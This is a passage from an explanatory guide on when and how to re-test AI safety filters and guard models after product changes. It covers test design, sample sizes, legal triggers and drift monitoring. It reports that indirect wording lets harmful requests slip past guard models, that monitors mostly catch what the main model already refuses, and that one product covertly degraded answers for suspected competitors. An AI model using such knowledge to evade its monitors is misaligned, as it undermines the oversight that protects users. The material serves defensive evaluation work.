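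Users also can't report false positives from a safeguard they can't see. At launch, Fable had another safeguard that made its answers worse, without telling users, when someone seemed to be developing a competing AI model. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The outcry began because people read about the safeguard in the system card, a technical document published at launch. Anthropic soon apologised and made the safeguard visible, and its revised system card describes a switch to an Opus model instead. The company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters. Complaints could then rise both because the filter made more mistakes and because users could now see them.

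A reproducible complaint is still useful because it gives the company a specific input to rerun. Customers who use Anthropic's API can also count refusals by the categories in its developer documentation, to see whether an increase comes from the biology filter or the cybersecurity filter. To calculate a false-positive rate, they would also have to determine which refused requests were harmless and know how many harmless requests they had sent in total.

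## Which product changes should trigger a re-evaluation?

Most product changes, such as a new button colour or an updated price, don't affect a safety filter. Product teams may release changes every day, so retesting the filter after each one would be slow and expensive. Waiting for complaints would be worse, because people rarely complain about harm the filter misses. A company therefore needs to identify the changes that matter before launch. It can do this by writing down the conditions under which the filter was validated and comparing each planned change with them.

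### Recording the validated conditions

For the shop's assistant, the record might look like this:

| Condition | What the shop tested |
|---|---|
| Filter | Version 3.2 of a vendor's guard model, threshold 0.8 |
| What the filter reads | Typed questions, order-lookup calls and results, final answers |
| Language | English |
| Length | Up to 400 words |
| Users | Retail customers |
| Main model | The exact version, with its prompt template |
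| Policy | The shop's content rules of March 2026 |
| Results | 1% false-positive rate and 90% detection, with the number of test items and the results by topic |

A vague entry such as "customer messages" would be useless because almost any change would seem to fit it, but a narrow record means more retesting later. If the shop expects to launch in Spain within a year, testing Spanish at the start may save time. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European regulation think tank, describes the same choice in EU law, where a company decides how broadly to define its first assessment.

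A project plan may omit how a change affects the filter's input. For example, a plan to add a connector might leave out that the connector's name will appear in every request. Famulare thought the presence of a connector's name had made Fable's filter react to "hello!". To catch such effects, an engineer can save the exact text the filter receives for a few simple requests, before and after the change, and compare the two.

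Banks keep similar inventories of their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to consider further analysis and review their existing controls when they extend a model beyond its original use.

### Matching the test to the change

If a change could affect the filter, the company can run a quick regression test or a full revalidation. A regression test reruns stored, labelled items through the changed product and compares the results with the old ones, to check that what used to work still works. A full revalidation repeats the original validation with newly labelled items from the new conditions.

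A regression test is useful only if the change can alter the results for the stored items. If the shop adds Spanish without changing its filter, the stored English questions will get the same scores as before, so the test will pass however badly the filter handles Spanish. New kinds of input therefore need new test items, while the old items are often enough to check a new filter version.

| Change | Assumption that may fail | Smallest adequate response |
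|---|---|---|
| New input source, such as retrieved documents | The filter receives only the kinds of text in its test set | Full revalidation with the new material; if the filter doesn't receive it, close the coverage gap first |
| New medium, such as images | The filter can read every input | Full revalidation of a filter that can read the medium |
| New language | The measured error rates apply to what customers write | Full revalidation in that language |
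| New tool | Harmless inputs look like those in the test, and harm shows in the wording | Full revalidation on the tool's calls and results |
| Different length limit | Inputs are no longer than those in the test, and the filter has room to reply | Full revalidation for longer inputs; quick test if the limit on the filter's own reply changes |
| New output format | The same content gets the same score in any format | Quick test with stored items converted to the new format |
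| New user group | Harmless questions cover the same topics and vocabulary | Full revalidation with the group's own questions |
| New prompt template | The text around a question doesn't affect its score | Quick test with stored questions in the new template; no test for a filter that reads only the question |
| New underlying model | Answers and internal states stay much the same | No test for a filter that reads only user text; quick test for an activation probe; full revalidation for an output filter |
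| New filter version | The same text gets the same score | Quick test on stored items for every validated condition |
| New policy | The stored labels are still correct | Full revalidation on the affected topics, with new labels |

These are minimum responses, and a company whose filter guards against severe harm may want to do more. If a quick test finds a large change, the company should fully revalidate the filter. To count a change as large, it could use Shire and Kim's cut-off for the false-positive rate, a doubling or halving, but it also needs a cut-off for the detection rate.

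Some changes are easier to test than they seem. If the shop only moves the threshold, it can check its stored scores against the new one without running the filter again. For a new format, a program can often convert the stored items, as Demirkiran and Ernstberger's did, so nobody has to relabel them.

A full revalidation also doesn't have to cover the whole product. CERRE notes that under the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, a company that modifies a product needn't repeat tests on aspects the modification doesn't affect. For example, adding Spanish doesn't require retesting English photo uploads.

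### A refund tool and a Spanish version

Suppose the shop plans to launch a refund tool and a Spanish version in the same week. Neither the tool nor the language is in its record, so each needs a full revalidation according to the table.

The refund tool means the filter must also handle proposed refund calls, each with an order number and an amount, and records of completed refunds. The tool also changes what customers type. People who used to ask where a parcel was may now write "this is robbery, give me my money back", which is harmless but which the filter might flag as a threat. The harmful test items should include refunds that nobody asked for, shown with the customer's actual request. A simple rule can stop refunds larger than the original payment.

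The Spanish test should cover the assistant's answers as well as customers' messages, including messages with missing accents or expressions from Mexico or Argentina.

The combination needs its own test because neither English refund requests nor Spanish delivery questions show how the filter handles refunds in Spanish. The shop decides in advance that it will accept a false-positive rate of up to 2% and a detection rate of at least 85%. Imagine that it gets these results:

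| Traffic | Share of harmless traffic | Test | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Order questions in English | 70% | Quick | 1.1% | 90% |
| Refunds in English | 15% | Full | 1.6% | 88% |
| Order questions in Spanish | 13% | Full | 1.8% | 86% |
| Refunds in Spanish | 2% | Full | 7.0% | 71% |

The overall false-positive rate is about 1.4%, well within the limit, but the filter fails on both measures for Spanish refund requests. The shop can launch the Spanish version and the English refund tool, and have Spanish-speaking staff handle those requests until the filter improves.

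English order questions got only a quick test because the customers' questions hadn't changed. They still needed testing because adding the refund tool puts its description into the main model's prompt. This can change the model's answers, and it changes the input of any filter that reads the full prompt.

### Who hears about a change and who can stop it

The product team should tell the filter's owner about a change while planning it, because collecting good Spanish test messages may take weeks. The filter's owner should then tell the staff who will deal with the consequences, which in the shop are the customer support team, the finance team and the people who review flagged messages, who may need a Spanish speaker. If other businesses use the assistant on their own sites, they need notice too, because their customers may find different messages blocked.

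Someone also needs the authority to stop the launch. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to get changes made. A junior engineer who maintains the filter may have the expertise but not the standing, and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date isn't independent.

Published safety policies don't always specify who makes deployment decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that xAI's framework didn't explicitly define how the company reaches them. The framework linked deployment to benchmark thresholds but also allowed expected benefits to outweigh a risk that a benchmark had identified.

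A clearer rule would name one person who must approve the test results and a more senior person who can overrule that decision in writing. If an urgent launch has to go ahead before testing is finished, the Federal Reserve advises banks to tell the people affected about the model's limitations and to consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The shop could offer the new tool to 1% of customers and cap refunds at £20.

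### Changes made by a vendor

The shop's own release process won't catch a change its filter vendor makes. The service Tuzhykov tested released new versions almost daily, and a vendor could also change a default setting or replace the model underneath its filter.

The law may not require suppliers to warn customers about changes. According to CERRE, the EU AI Act mostly does not address how companies in a supply chain should tell one another about modifications. A customer can ask for a contract that requires notice and lets it stay on a fixed version while it tests the next one. Large customers are more likely than small ones to get these terms.

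To check for vendor changes itself, the shop should also log the filter's version number with every decision and send the same few hundred stored items through the filter each day. If the items' scores change when the shop hasn't changed anything, the vendor probably changed the filter. Scores from some language models vary slightly between runs, so the shop first needs to measure that normal variation. This check can't detect changes in customers' messages, so the shop also needs to monitor live traffic.

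A vendor may keep its code and training data secret, but the customer can still measure the filter's errors. The Federal Reserve expects banks to apply the principles of validation and monitoring to vendors' models too, and says either the bank or an outside party can do the validation.

### What the law requires

Laws on online platforms and AI already require some companies to reassess risks when they change a product. Most of these requirements are for a general risk assessment, in which a filter test would be only one piece of evidence.

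| Rule | Who it covers | Trigger | Does it reach a filter test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Functions likely to have a critical impact on identified risks, and at least yearly | Only as part of a general risk assessment |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 9 | Services where users encounter one another's content | Any significant change to design or operation | Not explicitly, but the assessment must consider safety technology |
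| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "substantial modification" | Potentially, if the filter affects compliance |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Developers of models with systemic risk that sign it | Set points in a model's life and updates to its risk report | Potentially, for filters that limit systemic risks |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | No explicit test; the main duty is to publish a report |

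The shop probably falls outside all five, so testing the filter would be voluntary. A large social network that added the same kind of assistant could have duties under several of them.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks from their services, including their algorithmic systems, every year and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission says platforms must send the reports from these pre-launch assessments to it and to their national coordinator. According to *Systemic risk*, an explainer from the marketing news site PPC Land, assessments must account for differences between languages and regions. A Spanish launch could therefore matter legally as well as technically, but Article 34 sets no error rate for a filter.

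The UK duty has a lower threshold. Part 3 of the Online Safety Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, covers "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026), from the UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, says a change is very likely to be significant if it materially affects how well existing safety measures work or changes the kind of users a service expects. New functions and new approaches to moderation can also count. Very minor or routine changes don't count, although a fairly small change on a large service may.

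Ofcom lists product tests and the outputs of moderation systems as evidence services can use, so a filter test would fit into the assessment. But the duty concerns illegal content, so a service could satisfy it without measuring how often its filter blocks harmless messages.

It's less clear when the Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot. Figueiredo reported in November 2025 that Ofcom was deciding this case by case (*AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*). The law firm RPC advises businesses that add a chatbot to check whether its functions bring them under the Act, and to document their design choices (*Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*).

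The EU AI Act's trigger applies to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 3* of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* says the modified system should then undergo a new conformity assessment to show that it meets those requirements.

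CERRE proposes that official guidance recognise replaced guardrails, reconfigured filters and changed safety thresholds as possible substantial modifications. That would bring the Act much closer to requiring filter tests, but it is not current law. The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying them took effect on July 27, 2026. Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

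The EU also has a code for companies that make general-purpose AI models. In its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they run a full risk assessment before release and again before updating the report on the model, as well as lighter evaluations at set trigger points. The code's transparency chapter, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, also commits them to keeping the model's documentation current. These duties may cover a filter that a developer relies on to block help with weapons, but not a shop's refund filter.

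SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The law firm ZwillGen says the report includes the supported languages, output types and intended uses. This information overlaps with a record of validated conditions, but a developer can list a language without having tested its filter in it. Large developers must also publish a framework that covers how they assess their safety measures when deciding to deploy a model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). This requirement is closer to a filter test, but it covers only catastrophic risks.

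### Methods from banking and medicine

US guidance on checking bank models calls for checking whether a model still works as expected after changes in products, clients or market conditions. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued this guidance, SR 26-2, in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, which banks had followed for 15 years. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

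SR 26-2 doesn't require a bank to test its chatbot's filter, because the guidance isn't binding and excludes generative and agentic AI. It does cover other AI models, so it might apply to a small classifier used as a filter but not to a guard model built on a generative language model. The regulators plan to request information on generative and agentic AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

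Medical regulation offers a way to avoid a new review for every update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts "predetermined change control plans", in which a device maker describes planned changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. These plans cover a safety filter only if it is part of the device.

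A shop could write a similar plan for its filter. For example, the plan might let staff add help pages of the kinds already tested, as long as the results of a weekly regression test stay within set limits. The plan would not cover a page in a new language or a page of more than 400 words.

Such a plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses those ratings to set how readily it raises an alarm after surgery. An update improves the first system and stays within its change plan. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. A plan for updating a main model should therefore list every output filter and activation probe that depends on it.

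### Triggers or scheduled reviews

A company could instead review its filter on a fixed schedule, such as every January. This makes costs predictable and doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a change matters. It can also catch gradual changes in how people use the product. Ofcom recommends a review at least every 12 months because evidence can become outdated even if a service makes no significant changes.

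The drawback of yearly reviews is that a problem can go undetected for months. In the earlier example, a new coding agent raised the overall false-positive rate from 1.0% to 2.1%, which adds 11,000 false alarms for every million harmless requests. If the product gets a million such requests a month and launches happen at random times between reviews, the next review is six months away on average, and about 66,000 extra false alarms would build up by then. A test before the launch could have prevented most of them.

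Triggers have a different weakness, because many small changes can each fall below the line. Suppose that five updates to a prompt template each raise harmless scores by 0.1 in the earlier bell-curve example:

| Updates so far | False-positive rate | Increase over the previous version |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 1.3% | 30% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 28% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 27% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 25% |

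An alarm that requires the rate to double from one version to the next would never go off, even though the rate has more than tripled overall. If the company instead compares each version with the last full validation, the third update triggers the alarm. This fix works only for changes that a regression test can measure. Small additions to the product's topics or user groups may add up without affecting the stored items.

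To address a similar problem in the AI Act, CERRE suggests that regulators periodically check, as a backstop, whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It also warns that defining the term too broadly could discourage companies from improving their systems, and that the periodic checks would add to the compliance burden. CERRE's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input to the series containing the paper. They have an interest in lighter rules, but CERRE's concern is reasonable.

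Overly broad triggers can also make reviews less careful. If a company has 200 releases a month and only 10 could affect its filter, a trigger that selects 150 releases will cause at least 140 unnecessary reviews. Teams may start approving releases without checking them, much as Axelsson expected security staff to ignore alarms that were mostly false. If each review takes two working days, the reviews will also take up 300 working days a month.

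Narrow triggers that software can detect would help. A release system can automatically request a review when an engineer registers a new tool, enables a language or changes the model version. This also removes a busy team's temptation to call its own change "routine". A person still has to report changes in policy or in the intended users.

A company could measure how much a change affects behaviour instead of listing types of change. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has explored this approach for deciding when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one. For a filter, the company would still need test inputs that represent the new use, so it would have to know about a new language or tool before measuring its effect.

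The Digital Services Act combines yearly assessments with assessments before certain launches, and Ofcom's guidance does much the same. This combination makes sense for filters too, because testing before a launch can prevent a sudden failure, while scheduled reviews can catch slow changes and launches that nobody reported. A product that changes weekly may need a review every quarter. If a review shows that a type of change exempt from testing has caused errors, the company should start testing changes of that type before launch.

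## What should the re-evaluation measure, and how much data does it need?

A re-evaluation should measure the filter's false-positive and false-negative rates on the inputs that the changed product will send it. For the shop's refund tool, the steps would be:

1. Collect harmless refund requests, tool calls and records in the exact form the filter will receive.
2. Put harmful items, such as refunds that nobody asked for, into the same form and label them.
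3. Run the current filter on both sets at its deployed threshold.
4. Calculate both error rates separately for each surface, language and type of input.
5. Compare the results with limits chosen in advance, then launch the feature, fix the filter or delay.

The exact form includes everything around the customer's words, such as field names and standing instructions. If the company picks a new threshold after the test, it needs to check that threshold on fresh items, because a threshold tends to look best on the items used to choose it.

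Leaving out the harmless items can make a filter unusable. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose developers first set its thresholds on a benchmark with no safe text. Of the 520 items, 505 concerned crime, so the best benchmark score came from a crime threshold of only 0.025. After the developers reset the thresholds on a collection that included safe text, the classifier flagged 5.5% of safe items. No setting kept false alarms on safe text low and also beat a rival classifier on the original benchmark.

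### Test data before launch

Before launch, the feature has no real traffic, so the company has to use substitutes.

| Source | Strength | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed tool calls | Real formats and field names | Test records are tidy, and planned tasks leave out odd requests |
| Internal use | Real people using the whole product | Staff know how the product works and share a vocabulary |
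| Synthetic inputs | Any quantity, including rare languages and lengths | Text written by a model is cleaner and more uniform than customers' text |
| Old traffic converted to the new form | Customers' own words | Customers will ask for different things once the feature exists |

These biases will often make the false-positive rate look too low, though staff who deliberately try strange requests could make it look too high. It helps to use at least two sources and report their results separately. If the filter flags 1% of replayed records and 4% of records from internal use, the company should find out why before it relies on either figure.

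For the very long prompts in their tests, Kramár and colleagues added code on the same subject as each request. In the harmful versions, they put the request at the start, at the end or just before the last code repository, so a probe could not do well by reading only one part. They also used ordinary user traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing.

Stored traffic has a less obvious bias. If the company takes its harmless items only from requests that the old filter cleared, it will measure a false-positive rate of zero for that filter, because it has excluded every false alarm.

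### Curated prompts and real users

Public collections of prompts are another convenient substitute. The November 2026 study by Tehabsim and colleagues shows how badly thresholds set on one such collection, Dolly, can fit real users. They tested five jailbreak detectors with four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. MTK, HiddenDetect and the linear probe read the main model's internal states. GradSafe compares gradients, which show how training on a prompt would change the model. Windowed perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text.

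The table shows the share of 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, that were flagged. The thresholds were set on 200 Dolly prompts and were meant to flag 5%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
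| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise a rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher than that. On WildChat, the other collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations also exceeded 5%.

Setting thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought the false-positive rates close to 5%, but detection fell. With Vicuna, the linear probe's average detection rate across twelve groups of jailbreaks dropped from 76.5% to 40.3%. The earlier rate depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than intended. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that use the main model's internals averaged more than 41.6% detection with any model.

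AUROC, which ignores the threshold, would have hidden many of these failures. In 11 of the 16 combinations of those four detectors with a main model, at least one sizeable group of jailbreaks had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% target. A benchmark average can also mislead, because it weights languages and input types by their share of the benchmark, not of the product's traffic. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) states that standard benchmarks can overstate robustness when the test items resemble the training data.

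The study's detection rates are for published jailbreaks and provide little evidence about ordinary harmful requests. Its false-positive rates are more relevant to a product launch, although some of the detectors were adapted from the originals and the two collections can't represent every product.

### How many harmless items

If a filter flags none of n independent harmless items, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1% for 300 items and about 0.1% for 3,000. This works because a filter with a false-positive rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of flagging none of the n items, which is about 5% when p = 1% and n = 300.

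But "no flags in 300" is a harsh test. A filter with a true rate of 0.5%, well within a 1% limit, would pass it only 22% of the time. A larger sample that allows some flags is fairer. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives a formula for detecting a rise from a known rate p₀ to a higher rate p₁:

N = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 800 items.

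This formula assumes the company knows the old rate exactly. If it estimates the old rate from a sample too, it needs more than twice as many items in each sample. The last column below uses a formula from *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for heart and chest surgeons.

| Rise to detect | Items needed if the old rate is known | Items needed in each sample if it is not |
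|---|---:|---:|
| False positives, 1% to 2% | 800 | 1,800 |
| False positives, 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 18,500 |
| False negatives, 10% to 20% | 70 | 160 |

These are approximations. A correction on the NIST page raises the 800 to about 900 and the 8,000 to about 9,000. NIST also suggests using the approximation only when the sample is large enough to expect at least five flags, which at a 1% rate means at least 500 items.

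Suppose the shop expects a false-positive rate of 1%, allows at most 2% and tests 900 harmless refund requests. Fifteen or more flags would be good evidence that the rate is above 1%. A filter with a true rate of 1% would flag that many about 4% of the time, and a filter with a true rate of 2% would do so about 79% of the time. Ten or fewer flags would be good evidence that the rate is below 2%. With 11 to 14 flags, the shop can't rule out either rate and should test more items.

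The shop needs a sample of this size for every group it wants to judge separately. Three surfaces, two languages and two input types make 12 groups and 10,800 items. Even if nothing has changed, 12 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 46% chance of raising at least one. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that corrects for this across all the comparisons, so users can't correct only for the ones they choose to report.

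The formulas also assume that the items are independent. Ten records from one customer's order may share the phrase that triggers the filter, so they give the shop less information than ten records from different customers would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true standard errors 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported. The paper's remedy for related items is to resample whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. For an agent, the equivalent would be to resample whole tasks.

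### Why missed harm is harder to measure

Detecting a rise in the false-negative rate from 10% to 20% takes about 70 harmful items. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, someone would have to label about 700,000 live requests to find that many. Smaller samples give very rough estimates. If the filter catches 18 of 20 harmful items, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%.

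A language model can label far more items than people can, but it makes mistakes of its own. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate such a judge's errors from a small set of human labels, then correct for them:

rate the judge reports = f + (t − f) × true failure rate

Here t is the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and f is the share of correct results that it wrongly labels as failures. With t = 90% and f = 5%, the judge would label 6.7% of results as failures for a filter that is wrong 2% of the time. The method also subtracts a margin because t and f are estimates. With 1,000 human labels and 10,000 from the judge, a filter would meet a 2% limit only if the judge labelled less than about 5.5% of its results as failures. A filter that is really wrong 1% of the time would average 5.9% and usually fail the test, so the shop would do better to use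 the 1,000 human labels alone. Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a much higher limit of 25%, and show that it beats human labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough.

Most companies will therefore have to construct harmful items. These can show whether the filter recognises particular kinds of harm in the new form, but not the live false-negative rate, which depends on what people actually send. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows how much wording matters. Karne tested guard models on 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt. At a 1% false-positive rate, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 59% and 76%. A team that writes only blunt test items could greatly overestimate how much harmful content its filter catches.

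Constructed items are most informative in paired comparisons, where the shop runs the same harmful request in the old form and the new one. Any difference in the filter's verdict then comes from the form. The shop should also record whether the main model carries out each request. In Karne's study, the filters were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that the main model refused as one that it answered, so a good overall detection rate can come largely from requests the model would have refused anyway.

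### Shadow runs

A shadow run on live traffic can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes one for a program that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabrication. On the first production run, a rule against repeated boilerplate fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared. The offline test missed this because it included only four harmless cases. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the program then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That record is consistent with a false alarm on up to 11% of days, and it doesn't show how well the program detects fabrication.

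Because harm is rare, the share of traffic flagged in a shadow run gives a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate without any labelling. This estimate is less precise when there are few flags. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or 19 extra refusals. With so few, the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

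To look for missed harm, reviewers can label a random sample of the unflagged items and another sample of items that scored just below the threshold. The second sample will probably contain more harmful items, but it excludes any that the filter scored very low.

A new feature produces no live traffic until people can use it, and a filter in a shadow run doesn't block anything, so users need another safeguard during the run. For the refund tool, the shop could have staff approve every refund.

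### Staged release and stopping rules

After the shadow run, the shop could turn the filter on and offer the tool to 1% of customers, then 10%, then 50%, then everyone. It should write down its stopping rules before the first stage. For example, it might pause if either of these happens:

- The filter wrongly flags 15 or more of 900 harmless refund requests.
- The filter misses 16 or more of 100 constructed harmful items sent through the live system, with refunds disabled for the test account.

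If the filter's detection rate is still 90%, the second rule will stop the release by mistake about 4% of the time. If detection has fallen to 80%, the rule will stop it about 87% of the time. Each stage needs new harmful items, because an unchanged filter will usually classify the old ones the same way. The shop should also stop the release at once if it confirms that the tool has paid a large refund nobody requested, whatever the averages are.

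Checking too often causes needless pauses. If the shop tested a new sample every day for two weeks, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have a 51% chance of stopping a sound release. One planned check per stage avoids most of this problem.

### Choosing a remedy

If the filter fails the test, the best remedy depends on which error has grown.

| Remedy | What it can improve | What it can make worse |
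|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold on one surface | False positives there | Missed harm there |
| Lower threshold on one surface | Missed harm there | False positives there |
| Reformatting the inputs | False positives caused by unfamiliar notation | Missed harm, if the new format drops the part that revealed it |
| Retraining on the new form | Either error on the new inputs | Either error on the old inputs |
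| Second model that reviews flagged items | False positives | Missed harm, if it releases harmful items |
| Delaying the feature | Both errors on the new inputs | Honest customers go without the feature |

Separate thresholds are quick to set and don't affect other surfaces. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to set them for phishing filters, using a sample of 2,000 harmless emails. To aim for a 1% false-positive rate, a filter flagged a new email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 had scored at least as high. This guarantees an average false-positive rate of 1% or less, as long as new harmless emails resemble the sample. If 5% of harmless mail were of a new kind, the guarantee would weaken to 6%, so a new feature needs its own sample.

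In their results, the stricter threshold also lowered detection. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the filter, false positives fell from 4.0% to 0.8% and detection from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, false positives fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o had given only ten different scores, so the next available threshold was far stricter than necessary. Averaging three runs produced finer scores, which raised detection to 73.2%, with 0.5% false positives.

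Reformatting is worth trying when the new harmless inputs differ from the old ones mainly in notation. In Liu's tests, removing field names cut PIGuard's false alarms by two-thirds, with almost no change in detection at the default threshold.

Retraining can reduce both missed harmful requests and false alarms, but the result depends on the balance of harmful and harmless examples. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and it then detected 98% of those that the main model would answer, up from 24%. False alarms on harmless text also rose. Adding harmless requests in matching wordings reduced the false alarms, and the filter still detected 89%. Retraining takes longer than moving a threshold, and the company must then retest the filter on its old inputs.

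A second model that reviews only flagged items can't recover harm that the first filter missed. If the first filter catches 90% of harm and the second confirms 90% of those catches, overall detection falls to 81%. *SIRF* (2026) describes a working content-control system in which a second model released about 20% of the first model's false positives. The paper gives no figure for harmful cases released by mistake.

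To reduce missed harm as well, the company has to lower the first filter's threshold so that the second model receives more items. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their first cascade, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. It refused 0.036% of production traffic, almost the same as the 0.038% for an earlier single filter, and needed less than a fifth of the computation.

Delaying the launch makes sense when the filter misses serious harm and no other safeguard can catch it. The company can also delay only part of it, as in the example where staff handle Spanish refund requests.

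The riskiest choice is to raise the threshold for the whole product because customers are complaining. In the earlier bell-curve example, the coding agent had a false-positive rate of 6.4%. Lowering it to 1% means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.29, which cuts the agent's detection rate from 75% to 39%. Raising the threshold for chat users too cuts their detection rate by the same amount, although their false-positive rate was already 1%. The product's overall false-positive rate would drop from 2.1% to about 0.2%, so most of the complaints would probably stop. But the filter would miss 61 of every 100 harmful requests instead of 25, and the company would find this out only by testing the filter on labelled harmful items.

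## Can monitoring catch a shift that no one announced?

Some shifts happen without a product release, so nothing prompts a re-evaluation. Customers may find a new use for the shop's assistant, a news story may change what they ask, or a vendor may update its filter without telling anyone. Monitoring means continuously checking the live system for signs of these shifts. This is difficult mainly because live traffic has no labels. A log may record that the filter passed a message with a score of 0.12, but not whether passing it was correct.

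A monitor therefore tracks stand-ins, which are measurements that tend to change when the filter's errors do.

| Stand-in | What a change can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | The filter is receiving different inputs, even if none reaches the threshold | Whether the new scores are wrong |
| Flag rate | A surge of flags, often false alarms | Harm that the filter passes |
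| Text representations | New topics, languages or formats, even if scores stay the same | Whether the filter handles them well |
| Disagreement with a second filter | Items that at least one filter gets wrong | Errors that both filters make |
| Appeals | False alarms, with the exact input | Missed harm, and false alarms that nobody reports |
| Abandoned tasks | False alarms that made users give up | Whether the filter or something else, such as a slow page, made them leave |

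The flag rate is the easiest stand-in to track, but Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm the filter misses is counted as passed traffic, so it doesn't change the number of blocks. Appeals and abandoned tasks have the same weakness. The other three stand-ins can respond to missed harm, but they also respond to harmless changes.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

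The sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test looks for a change in the distribution of scores. It works as follows:

1. Save a reference sample of scores from a period when the filter was working well.
2. Keep a window of the most recent scores. When a new score arrives, drop the oldest.
3. For every possible cut-off, calculate the share of reference scores and the share of window scores at or below it.
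4. Find the largest gap between the two shares.
5. Raise an alarm if that gap exceeds a limit, the alarm line.

Suppose the reference scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30, and the last five live scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.25.

| Cut-off | Reference scores at or below it | Window scores at or below it | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
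| 0.10 | 80% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 100% | 0.10 |

The largest gap is 0.40. If the next score is 0.22, it replaces the oldest score (0.02) in the window. Only 20% of the window's scores are then at or below 0.10, so the gap grows to 0.60 and crosses the alarm line of 0.50. A filter with a threshold of 0.80 would have flagged none of these scores, so its flag rate would not change.

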